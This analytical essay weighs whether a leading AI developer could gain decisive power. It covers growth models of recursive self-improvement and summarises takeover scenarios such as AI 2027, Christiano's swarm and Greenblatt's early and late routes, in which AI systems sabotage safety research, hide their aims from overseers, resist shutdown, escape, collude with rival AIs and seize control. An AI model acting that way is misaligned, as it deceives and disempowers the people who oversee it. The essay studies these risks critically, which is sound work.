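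A much simpler way to estimate *r*, when growth is steady, is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that both have roughly tripled each year, which puts *r* at about 1, the threshold. Other published estimates of algorithmic progress that they list would give 2.1 (if efficiency grows tenfold a year) or 0.8 (if it grows two and a half times). Their measure of effort also includes compute for experiments. Chan and colleagues point out that *r* is lower when only labour grows, so these estimates are somewhat less favourable to an explosion than they appear.

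Several biases are hard to remove. Training compute grew enormously over the years the estimates cover, so gains that only larger training runs made possible may look like gains from research, which would make *r* too high. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make *r* too low. Ho and Whitfill used the number of paper authors to measure the number of researchers, and nobody knows which neighbouring fields to include. The step from *S* to *R* is fairly reliable when better software means more copies of the same AI, but much less reliable when it means a smarter one.

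Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* gives a probability of about 60% that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. The EA Forum version calls the model "extremely basic" and expresses little confidence in its specific numbers. That caution seems right. The evidence makes acceleration after full automation plausible, perhaps more likely than not, but given the intervals, an *r* below 1 would not be surprising.

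All this concerns full automation. Cunningham and colleagues derive a different threshold for today's partial automation. A model one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, would have to make research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the recent figure at about 9%, based on a self-reported speed-up that they think is too high, and they expect the figure to rise.

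### What acceleration does to a three-month lead

Suppose two developers have the same compute and follow the same path, three months apart. Once AI does all the research, the leader's software takes six months to double, and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the last. The doublings take 6 months, 4.8 months, 3.84 months and so on, which add up to 30 months. At month *t*, the ratio between the leader's software and the follower's is

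$$\left(\frac{33-t}{30-t}\right)^{3.1}$$

The exponent is 1/(λ − β), here about 3.1. The lead's effect depends on its size relative to the time left before month 30. Three months is a small part of that time at the start and a very large part near the end.

| Month | Each doubling takes 20% less time | Doubling time constant | Each doubling takes 20% more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
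| 12 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 24 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 29 | 74 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The lead in time is three months in every cell of the table. The follower grows today at the rate the leader did three months ago, so the ratio widens when the leader's growth rate is rising, stays the same when it is constant, and shrinks when it is falling. This is the strongest theoretical support for premise 2. Ord likewise argues, in general terms, that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making it more likely that the winner takes all.

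The equation gives infinitely good software at month 30, an artefact of treating improvement as continuous. Real improvement happens in rounds, because somebody has to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next one. Ord proves that if rounds can't get shorter than some minimum length, capability stays finite at every date, however much each round adds. The feedback loops in AI progress take anywhere from seconds (rewriting the software that surrounds a model) to months (training a new model) to decades (replacing today's chip-making machines), and Ord expects each to reach a minimum length. If every round still adds a fixed proportion, growth becomes exponential at a fast but constant rate.

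If a floor of this kind limits doublings to one a month, the leader reaches that limit around month 26 and the follower around month 29. From then on the leader stays three doublings ahead, so the ratio remains at 8 and never approaches 74.

A ceiling on software would have a larger effect. If the leader stopped improving at month 27, say because no better algorithm exists for its chips, the follower would catch up at month 30. The lead would then matter only if the leader used those three months to gain something lasting. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data, and thinks an explosion might stop well short of the best possible intelligence. In a comment on the LessWrong version of the paper on how big an explosion would be, one of the Forethought authors accepted that the uncertainty about these limits is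 much wider than their model assumes. This wider uncertainty makes both a small explosion and a very large one more likely.

The meaning of a ratio of 8 or 74 is also unclear. *S* measures efficiency, and Ord says the standard model describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. A company with 74 times as many AI researchers of the same quality has a large advantage in research, but it might not win 74 times as many lawsuits or battles. How progress looks also depends on the scale used. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, the usual measure, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

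### Whether compute limits the speed-up

The simplest version of the growth equation leaves out experiments. AI researchers have to test ideas by training models, and a million extra researchers can't test anything if every chip is already busy. Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a constant-elasticity formula. With equal weights on research labour *L* and compute for experiments *K*, research output is

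$$Y=\left(\tfrac12 L^{\rho}+\tfrac12 K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

In this example, *L*, *K* and therefore *Y* equal 1 today, and *K* stays at 1 while *L* grows. If ρ is negative, $L^{\rho}$ shrinks towards zero and *Y* can never exceed $2^{-1/\rho}$. If ρ is −1, output can at most double, however much research labour grows. If ρ is −0.2, output can grow at most 32-fold. If ρ is zero or positive, there is no limit.

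These two values of ρ would be hard to tell apart in practice. Ten times as much labour multiplies output by 1.8 if ρ is −1 and by 2.8 if it is −0.2. A thousand times as much labour, roughly the step from thousands of human researchers to millions of AI ones, multiplies output by 2 and 10 respectively. So data from a period when labour and compute grew moderately are of little use for predicting the extreme case.

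The limit also affects how far a lead would widen. Suppose the pace of progress rises in proportion to research output and then stays constant. With a twofold speed-up, the six-month doubling time falls to three months, and a three-month lead grows from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 2. With a tenfold speed-up, three months allows five doublings, so the leader is 32 times ahead. A one-off speed-up can therefore open a large gap without an explosion, if it is big enough and the follower gets it three months later.

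There are no good estimates of ρ. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to use changes in the relative prices of labour and compute to estimate how easily AI companies substitute one for the other, but the results were inconclusive. The answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues report that if they do, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion.

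One reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the effective supply of compute grows with the software. A summary of Eth and Davidson's report argues that training runs and experiments could speed up progressively in this way. This works if small experiments are informative enough, but not if researchers need to test ideas at full scale, because better algorithms improve the main training run and the experiments equally. In 2024 OpenAI used an estimated 10% of its research compute for final training runs. The other 90% would have been enough for only nine more runs of that size, and that number never rises if the company always uses its efficiency gains to train a better model on the same compute.

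There is evidence on both sides of this narrower dispute. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models to large ones, and AI researchers might get better at it. Some algorithmic advances need no experiments at all. But Cunningham and colleagues consider it established that much past progress came from algorithms that help large models more than small ones. In their extreme version, capability equals $\min(A,T)\times T$, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 100, improving the algorithms from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, and further improvement has no effect until the developer gets more compute.

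AI companies could settle much of this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that they give teams random amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Until companies do this, a modest speed-up and a very large one both remain plausible, and premise 2 is much weaker if the speed-up is modest.

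### Other objections to recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems, could stall for reasons largely unrelated to chip supply, including the time each new system takes to develop. Large training runs can take three months or more, and adding researchers doesn't shorten them. Developers can improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, or use more efficient algorithms to shorten training, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much these methods can help. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that checking each new system may take longer as systems become more complex, and that a larger gain in one generation need not make the next arrive sooner.

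Another problem is that AI may be good at only some parts of research. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper. The total cost falls only by about half, because the other process costs as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while, then stalls until AI can improve the remaining parts. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. A counterargument is that AI keeps taking over new parts of the work. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research produces an explosion despite such bottlenecks, but they have no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

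Practitioners often describe the same problem as one of judgement. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked three researchers what could prevent superintelligence by 2036. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines, said that each new model impresses people until they find where its judgement is weak, and that this cycle might repeat more often than anyone expects. A model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make its user a hundred times more productive. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra imagined AI that excels at whatever developers turn into a benchmark or a training environment but never quite works in the real world, though he considered this unlikely.

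Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that narrow progress in AI research leads to general progress in AI. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to translate text, but it also works for images and much else. AI research also has measures of success that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Critics object that choosing a good measure and building the data for it is most of the work. Patel reports a study of models and data from 2019 to 2026 in which better data explained more of the progress in initial training than better architectures did. But most of the better data came from improved filtering and model-generated text, neither of which required expertise in other fields.

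This answer is decent for language, code and mathematics, but weaker for skills that a system can learn only from slow or expensive feedback, such as running a biology laboratory or managing a long negotiation. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration confined to narrow skills is more likely in the near term than a general one. In that case, the first developer could be far ahead in programming, mathematics and perhaps hacking while its systems remained ordinary at everything else. Such a lead might help a system gain compute, as premise 5 requires, but premise 6 would be much harder to satisfy.

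### How imitation and theft close a lead

A real follower, unlike the one in the example so far, could learn from the leader by reading its papers, hiring its staff, studying its products or training on its models' answers. It could also steal the weights (the learned parameters) of the leader's models. Weights are the most valuable thing to take, because the thief can then skip both the research and the training run, though it still needs chips to use them at scale.

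Copying limits how far ahead the leader is in time, but not necessarily as a ratio. If a rival can always obtain whatever the leader had one month earlier, the leader is still almost 9 times ahead at month 29 of the example. The ratio is 74 with a three-month delay and 3.5 with a two-week delay. As the leader speeds up, a rival has to copy faster and faster to keep the ratio the same. One theft of the weights at month 24 would bring the rival level at once, but a gap would reopen if the leader then improved its security and the rival took a month to put the weights to use.

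This weakens the common argument that leads in AI are short because rivals have always caught up within months, since a constant delay is reassuring only while progress is steady. Secrecy may also increase once a company automates its research. Chan and colleagues point out that developers use their best systems internally first, and that outsiders might not notice extensive automation. A rival that learns from released products would then be studying systems several generations old.

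On the other hand, an explosion makes theft far more attractive, and states can spend much more on it than companies usually spend on defence. A leader with thousands of AI researchers working through one network may also have more to protect. There is little public evidence about how quickly or how often a determined state could steal the most advanced weights, and the growth models use an assumed value. Kokotajlo's point about public ideas also applies here, since a follower can use them without stealing anything.

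### How revenue and investment widen a lead

In the examples, both developers also had the same compute throughout. This assumption matters more than the three-month lead. If λ is 1, halving a developer's compute halves its pace. A follower that starts level with the leader but has half as much compute is about 30 times behind by month 24, while one with equal compute and a three-month delay is 3.5 times behind. A follower that starts three months late with twice the compute catches up at month 6 and then pulls ahead. So the first company to automate its research may not keep the lead if a richer company or a state is close behind.

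A leader can try to secure more compute by selling access to its systems and using the revenue to buy chips, which help it build better AI that brings in more revenue. Cunningham and colleagues treat this loop as already operating in AI companies, whose revenue has typically grown about threefold a year. Most of these companies' spending is still funded by investors rather than customers, so in the short run their ability to buy compute depends mainly on whether investors believe they will win. If investors believe the leader will win, it can outbid its rivals for existing chips, speeding up its own progress and slowing theirs.

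Adding to the world's supply of chips takes much longer. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, Sytsma (2026) gives two and a half to six and a half years for a chip factory and roughly one to five and a half for a data centre. An explosion that lasts 30 months would be over before most new factories opened. Within that period, a leader can gain compute mainly by taking a larger share of what exists or is already under construction, and its suppliers, its landlords or the government could refuse to let it do so.

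The loop also discourages secrecy. A company that keeps its best systems to itself faces Christiano's objection about projects that refuse to trade, and one that sells them gives rivals something to copy. The main way to avoid this dilemma is a fast software explosion, which could give the leader a large advantage using the compute it already has. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) therefore expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company. An explosion that also depends on designing and manufacturing chips would spread power across many countries and industries. The more compute limits research, the more the outcome would resemble this second case.

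### RAND's model of economic dominance

Sytsma's model combines the forces that close a lead with those that widen it. It tracks the gaps between two economies, a leader and a follower, in AI quality, AI use, hardware and capital. The model assumes that AI can do any work a human can and that AI systems are reliable. It leaves out loss of control, so it does not address misalignment. The leader is best read as a country or a bloc of countries, because a company would have to grow enormously to fit the description.

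When hardware is plentiful, the core of the model is a pair of equations for the quality gap *q* and the deployment gap *d*, both measured in logarithms:

$$\dot q=-a\,q+b\,d,\qquad \dot d=-e\,d+f\,q$$

Here *a* and *e* are the rates at which imitation and competition close the gaps. The coefficient *b* measures how strongly wider use of AI in an economy improves that AI, and *f* measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use. If *a* and *e* are positive, the follower catches up when *ae* is larger than *bf*. With *a* and *e* at 0.2 and *b* and *f* at 0.1, *ae* is 0.04 and *bf* is 0.01, so the gaps close. If *b* and *f* are 0.9 instead, *bf* is 0.81 and the gaps widen without limit, even though each gap would close by itself. The model represents an intelligence explosion as a negative *a*, meaning that a quality gap feeds its own growth. The gaps then widen whatever the other values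 are.

If hardware is scarce, a different loop can keep the leader ahead. Higher income pays for more hardware, more hardware allows wider use, and wider use improves the AI. The follower catches up if imitation and the spread of hardware are fast enough compared with this reinvestment. Slow capital markets delay the outcome but don't change whether the lead widens or narrows.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values for the uncertain quantities, giving the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The table averages the runs with fast and slow capital markets.

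| Head start | Gaps close | Gaps widen, but income gap under 100-fold at year 20 | Income gap reaches 100-fold by year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| 6 months | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| 12 months | 20% | 29% | 51% |
| 24 months | 21% | 19% | 60% |

A longer head start makes extreme dominance more common but hardly affects whether the gaps close. Whether they close depends on the feedback between the variables, which is equally strong whether the leader starts three months or two years ahead. Among the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% involved an intelligence explosion, and almost all the rest came from reinvestment in hardware.

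These percentages depend on the range of values Sytsma chose and are not probabilities. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from −0.5 to 0.3, so five eighths of the runs had an intelligence explosion, and therefore widening gaps, whatever the other parameters were. The −0.5 comes from combining Eth and Davidson's work on software explosions with two guesses, that half of software progress matters for the quality gap and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up remains after rivals imitate it. The calculation also treats a difference in growth rates as the coefficient on the gap, which is correct only when the leader is about 2.7 times ahead. Even the fastest imitation in the range, at *a* = 0.3, takes 2.3 years to halve a gap, which is slow if rivals can match a new model within months, as they often have.

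The gap also widens more slowly than in the software example. In runs with an intelligence explosion, it took about ten years on average for the income gap to reach a hundredfold, because AI has to spread through an economy before it raises income. The model is therefore better evidence that a short lead can become permanent than that this would happen too fast for anyone to respond.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. A strong package of measures that restricted the leader's hardware and slowed its research prevented the hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of those with one. Acting earlier raised the 12% to about 25%. A fivefold income gap is easy to see in economic statistics, but in a software explosion inside one company, a rival would have to notice the lead before the company's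 income had changed much.

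## Written scenarios and war games of an AI takeover

Growth models can estimate how far ahead one developer might get, but premises 3 to 6 also depend on decisions that these models don't describe, such as whether a board switches off its best system or a general trusts that system with weapons. Several researchers have tried to work through such decisions by writing out a takeover month by month, so that each step has to follow from the one before.

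In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues follow a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 until AI systems seize the world in 2030. They wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They also drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, war games in which participants play governments, company leaders and AI systems and respond to one another's moves. These exercises are a useful check because authors can easily make every character react as the plot requires.

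AI 2027 was written without a planned ending. The takeover ending came first, and a second branch was added later to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same beginning. The story is set in 2027 because that seemed the most likely single year for the decisive advances, though the team's median estimates were somewhat later.

Kokotajlo had tried the same method in 2021. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he deleted the last chapter, on 2027, because AI in the scenario was starting to automate its own development and there was too much uncertainty. *AI 2027* is largely about that period. In the chapters he kept, written more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, he anticipated American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

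### The race branch of AI 2027

In the story, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its competitors at the end of 2025 and concentrates on systems that are good at AI research. These systems are named Agent-1 to Agent-5.

| Date in the story | Speed of algorithmic progress, relative to humans alone | What the leading systems do |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 times | Write code under human direction |
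| January 2027 | 3 times | Work in teams, each managed by a human researcher |
| March 2027 | 4 times | Do all the coding |
| June 2027 | 10 times | Do most of the research |
| September 2027 | 50 times | Outperform every human researcher and handle the company's cybersecurity |

By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are thinking at about 50 times human speed, equivalent to 15 million people working at normal speed. Progress speeds up only 50-fold because experiments have to wait for chips. Even a 50-fold speedup is a strong assumption, because in the earlier example of a compute bottleneck with ρ at −0.2, no amount of research labour could raise output more than 32-fold.

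OpenBrain's lead over the main Chinese project falls from about six months in 2026 to two in August 2027, partly because Chinese spies steal Agent-2. The Chinese project then has the tenfold speed-up that OpenBrain had in June, while OpenBrain has reached 25-fold. The growth equation predicts this widening gap when the delay stays the same. At the speeds in the story, OpenBrain makes roughly six years of ordinary algorithmic progress in August and September. By November, a chip shortage has left the Chinese project three months behind.

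Agent-4's misalignment comes from its training. OpenBrain mostly rewards it for succeeding at difficult tasks, and can reliably reward honesty only where someone can check the answer. Agent-4 comes to want to continue AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. It treats the company's rules much as a profit-minded chief executive treats regulations. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on what aims such training would produce, so this is one guess among several.

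The story also suggests that developers may train copies to cooperate, an argument for premise 4 that the theoretical literature tends to leave out. OpenBrain sets research problems that a thousand copies have to solve together. No single copy of Agent-4 minds being shut down, but the collective tries to preserve itself and expand, as human organisations often do.

Monitoring partly works, and the decisive failure is a decision made by people who have heard the warning. Copies of the older Agent-3 find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research, and the safety team asks the company to stop using it. But the evidence is circumstantial, and the Chinese project is only two months behind. After a whistleblower leaks the team's memo, the government and the company set up a joint oversight committee, which votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 internally.

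Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests and hides this from its overseers. Agent-5 gains almost all its later power with permission. In November 2027 the committee gives it more freedom to develop products, lobby the government and help with defence research. In December it advises cabinet officials, military leaders and powerful members of Congress. By the middle of 2028 it controls all of OpenBrain's compute, and the company has released it to the public. It persuades the armed forces that China is building terrifying weapons, and they give it a larger role in their own weapons programmes. By the end of the year, special economic zones in America and China, where AI directs the work, are making a million robots a month.

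AI 2027 does not assume that Agent-5 can talk anyone into anything. It says the story would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because many officials already want to believe that Agent-5 is safe.

The Chinese system has worked out what Agent-5 is doing, since it would do the same. The two have different aims, but they agree to support each other against humans because a war between them would be worse for both. In 2029 they propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, replaces them. Consensus-1 serves a compromise between the two misaligned systems, although humans believe it will serve both countries. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

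*AI 2027* gives December 2027 as probably the last month when humans had a plausible chance of keeping control. This is well before the robot factories are built, and people could probably still have switched off the AI system Agent-5 if it had attempted a coup that month. The claim only makes sense if those people were about to lose the will to do so, because they depended on its advice and nothing had visibly gone wrong.

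The race branch is therefore only partly a case of rapid power accumulation. Premises 1 to 4 come true inside one company in less than a year. Premise 6 takes another two and a half years, during which humans hand over much of the economy and the armed forces, as they do on the broad-deployment path. Someone who thinks institutions would adopt AI slowly has reason to doubt this branch, even if they expect an intelligence explosion.

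In the slowdown branch, the committee decides to reassess and cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate. Outside experts help establish that the system is misaligned. OpenBrain shuts it down and builds safer successors that reason in readable English, while the government protects the company's lead by giving it compute from its American rivals. Premises 1 to 3 hold in both branches, and the outcome depends on premises 4 and 5. A very small group of humans keeps control, so the danger of a human power grab remains.

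The race ending is more of a forecast than the slowdown ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending by asking what seemed most plausible. For the slowdown ending, they started from the same decision point and asked how humans would most likely stay in control.

### Several contenders instead of one leader

A later scenario, written with the AI Futures Project's team, changes two assumptions. OpenBrain leads two American competitors by only a month, and Agent-4 fights back when people discover its misalignment.

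| | One leader | Several contenders |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's lead | Two to three months over China, about six over American rivals | One month over American rivals |
| Response to the warning | A committee keeps Agent-4 in use | The president orders its shutdown |
| Where Agent-4 gets resources | Its own company and government, through its successor | Foreign governments that agree to run it |
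| Who acts together | Copies of one model, later joined by the Chinese system | Agent-4 and the Chinese system, against a third AI |
| Outcome | The AI systems take everything | Humans keep the Earth and a quarter of space |

An early accident also affects the outcome. A competitor's system causes the deaths of four hospital patients by removing a safety check it had identified as possibly important. That company more than doubles the share of its compute used for safety, and its findings help the other competitor, Elaris Labs, build a mostly trustworthy system. When the evidence against Agent-4 comes out, the president can order its shutdown without giving up on advanced AI, because the Elaris system is nearly as good.

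Agent-4 escapes and allies with the leading Chinese system. It offers its services to dozens of governments that fear American domination, and more than a dozen accept, including Russia, India and Brazil. Many let it run some of their weapons. Even so, the two allied systems estimate only a 10% chance of taking over the world, and they expect that chance to fall because Elaris has far more compute. They threaten mass destruction and then negotiate. The Chinese system gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and the Elaris system holds the last quarter for America and its allies.

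Carlsmith's comparison between seizing power and cooperating leaves out bargaining, which is what Agent-4 does. A system with a 10% chance of winning a war can still demand a great deal if its opponents want to avoid the war, so humans can lose most of what they might have had even if premise 6 is false.

Competition only partly explains the better outcome. In the scenario, alignment is also slightly easier and the US government more competent, and the story depends on one contender being trustworthy. If all three systems were misaligned, they could divide the world among themselves. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, makes a similar point about armies that depend on AI. If the American and Chinese military systems were both severely misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if they had different aims. So having several contenders protects humans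 only if at least one has reason to side with them.

### Christiano's faster takeover

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, described how AI systems could take over quickly, without years of lobbying. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises the steps. A swarm of agents working inside an AI company gains effective control of the company, then copies itself to computers elsewhere. Billions of superhumanly capable copies take control of the infrastructure that runs on the internet, then overthrow the US government. Christiano considers the timing very uncertain but thinks this could plausibly happen within six to twelve months, and he puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than 1%.

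The scenario starts with an intelligence explosion inside one company. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that humans would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. This matters to the scenario because the systems would need to be good at politics and war after little practice at either.

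The new scenario partly answers Christiano's own 2014 argument that a state would probably confiscate a dominant company's assets. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a lecture in Toronto in which Christiano said that an AI system could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between people. If a government took drastic action to shut the system down, the public might not know whether the threat came from AI, from a company abusing AI or from the government itself. The state would still have the power to confiscate, but it might not get enough support to do so in time.

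Theft plays much the same role here as in *AI 2027*. Christiano worries that the US government could conclude that further development is unsafe after an adversary has already obtained the technology. It would then have to choose between continuing work it thinks is dangerous and stopping while its rival carried on. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports Christiano as saying that "extremely unsophisticated actors" have recently got inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their algorithmic work. Repairing security would take months, possibly a year, which is as long as the whole scenario might last.

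Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, finds the picture remarkably close to one Christiano might have outlined in 2016, except for its timing. Agreement between these scenarios is weaker evidence than it looks, because their authors have been reading and arguing with one another for years, and a step that appears in several scenarios may have a single origin.

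The last step, gaining military power, is the hardest to accept. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, takes recent cases of AI agents escaping test environments and hacking companies seriously, but doubts that they are precursors to rogue AI overthrowing governments by force. Steckler thinks that seizing military power is much harder than such stories suggest, and that poorly controlled military AI is a more immediate danger. This objection applies more strongly to Christiano's scenario than to the race branch of *AI 2027*, in which Agent-5 doesn't have to capture an army because generals hand over the work. In Christiano's scenario, a swarm that moves within a year of the first research automation would probably face armed forces that still relied mainly on humans.

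### Acting early, acting late and winning by numbers

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes routes to takeover that differ in the same way. In the early routes, misaligned systems act soon after they take over a company's research, using its compute for their own purposes and passing their aims on to later models. In the late routes, the systems behave well until people have given them robots, factories or weapons, and then turn against those people.

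A system choosing between seizing power early and waiting has to weigh the weakness of an early attempt against the risk of being replaced. It could also combine the two by securing its successors' loyalty early and seizing power late, as Agent-4 does. This seems more dangerous than either route alone, because a system with loyal successors loses its main reason to hurry. Several years of good behaviour in deployment would then be weak evidence that it had not already secured their loyalty.

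The pace of progress also affects the choice. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, from August 2026, Greenblatt's median expectation is that fully automating AI research would bring four or five years' worth of progress in one year. Systems that beat humans at every job would then probably arrive within that year. At that speed, a system with little chance of success in March might have a good chance by September, if it lasted until then. Robots and factories could not multiply nearly as fast, so early routes to takeover would have to rely on hacking, persuasion and existing machines.

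Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI systems might not need to be smarter than people to take over. Training a system takes far more computation than running it, so whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. If those copies worked together against humans, they would be as numerous as the people of a large country, and they could earn money to buy more chips.

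Suppose training takes $10^{30}$ operations and each copy needs $10^{14}$ operations a second. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the computation used for training could run roughly 300 million copies for a year. If each copy needs 100 times as much computation, for example because it has to reason at length before every action, the number falls to 3 million. The result depends on the ratio of training computation to the computation each copy needs. Nobody knew this ratio for human-level systems in 2022, and a change in how such systems work can shift it by orders of magnitude.

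Later estimates are lower than 300 million. *AI 2027* has 15 million human-speed equivalents, about a twentieth as many, and Chan and colleagues' estimate for a leading developer starts in the millions. A few million tireless experts could still do a lot of damage, but they would not outnumber humans, and most would be in a limited number of data centres whose power supply people controlled. Companies also need chips for experiments and training. In the scenario's June 2027, OpenBrain uses only 6% of its compute to run copies of Agent-3.

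The number of copies alone supports premise 1 much better than premise 6. A company with a few million AI researchers has an enormous advantage in research, but to win a conflict, the copies would also need people or machines that could act for them outside the data centre. Getting that help is the step that separates Greenblatt's early routes from the late ones.

### How much a detailed story can prove

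Each detail added to a story makes it less probable, because one more thing has to happen, but usually makes it more convincing. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this with professional forecasters in the early 1980s. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then break off relations. An invasion followed by a break can't be more likely than a break alone, but the second group gave a higher estimate, because the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

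The race branch has many such links, and ten of them at 80% each would give the whole sequence a probability of about 11%. But, as with the six premises, some links can change without changing the ending. For example, OpenBrain could be first by a different margin, or the final attack could take another form. The probability of a takeover is the total probability of all the scenarios that end in one, and any single scenario contributes only a tiny part of it.

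The ending clearly depends on the oversight committee's vote. If two members had changed sides, OpenBrain would have stopped using Agent-4, at least for a while. The ending also depends on the Chinese theft, since a six-month lead would have made a pause much easier to defend. Evidence about how governments behave when a rival is close behind is therefore more relevant to this story than evidence about, say, robot factories.

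The later steps are also difficult to predict because they depend on the strategy of a superhuman system. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare this to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. An observer who can't predict the moves can still predict who will win, but chess players start with equal forces and agreed rules. A misaligned system would start with its opponents owning the chips, the power stations and the weapons, so a scenario needs to explain how better strategy would overcome that disadvantage.

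In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecasts, which few scenario writers do. They found that quantitative measures of AI progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most qualitative predictions were on schedule. In July 2026 they revised the 65% figure to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis of newer data.

The results behind this average varied widely. They had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. It rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The length of programming tasks that AI could complete grew almost exactly as fast as a central run of their model implied, but at only 66% of the pace shown on their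 published graph, which contained an error.

The aggregate also depends on the method. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75% on the original data, though Lifland and Kokotajlo think this is a worse indicator. At 65% of the predicted pace, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of falling within 2027. They expected slower growth in compute and staff to delay it further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, though the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in November 2026.

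This is a respectable record for such specific predictions, and it counts against treating the scenario as mere fiction. But the graded predictions are about 2025, which the authors forecast largely by extending existing trends. How much AI speeds up AI research, the quantity premise 1 depends on most directly, was one of the measures that fell behind, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the starting point. The grades also don't test whether a system like Agent-4 would be misaligned, whether its copies would act together or whether a government would trust it, so even perfect benchmark predictions would leave premises 3 to 6 untested.

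For those premises, a scenario is more useful for finding assumptions than for forecasting. To explain why nobody could read Agent-4's thoughts, Kokotajlo and colleagues assumed that developers would let AI systems reason in an internal code that humans can't follow. They add that if the first systems to automate AI research still reasoned mostly in faithful English, people would notice misalignment much more easily and the story would be more optimistic. Researchers can check whether this condition holds before anyone builds such a system.

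Writing out a scenario also shows where steps are missing. In the slowdown branch, Agent-4 lets humans shut it down without much of a fight, although it has superhuman hacking skills and has been planning against them for weeks. The scenario with several contenders assumes that a system in that position might well resist, and was written partly to find out what would follow. In the race branch, OpenBrain's American competitors are only about six months behind in the summer of 2027 and have capable systems and good reasons to expose a rival, but they also play almost no part in what happens afterwards.

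## Measurements of AI research speed and of the gap between developers

The scenarios assume a speed for AI research, but outsiders can measure it, at least roughly, if a company gives them access. In 2026 Anthropic gave access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far on premise 1. It provides much less evidence on premise 2, because METR examined only one developer.

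### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic ran for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews with staff. The team also examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Some of the scores came from models Anthropic had not released. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR did not ask to try those models itself, so it relied on records and interviews.

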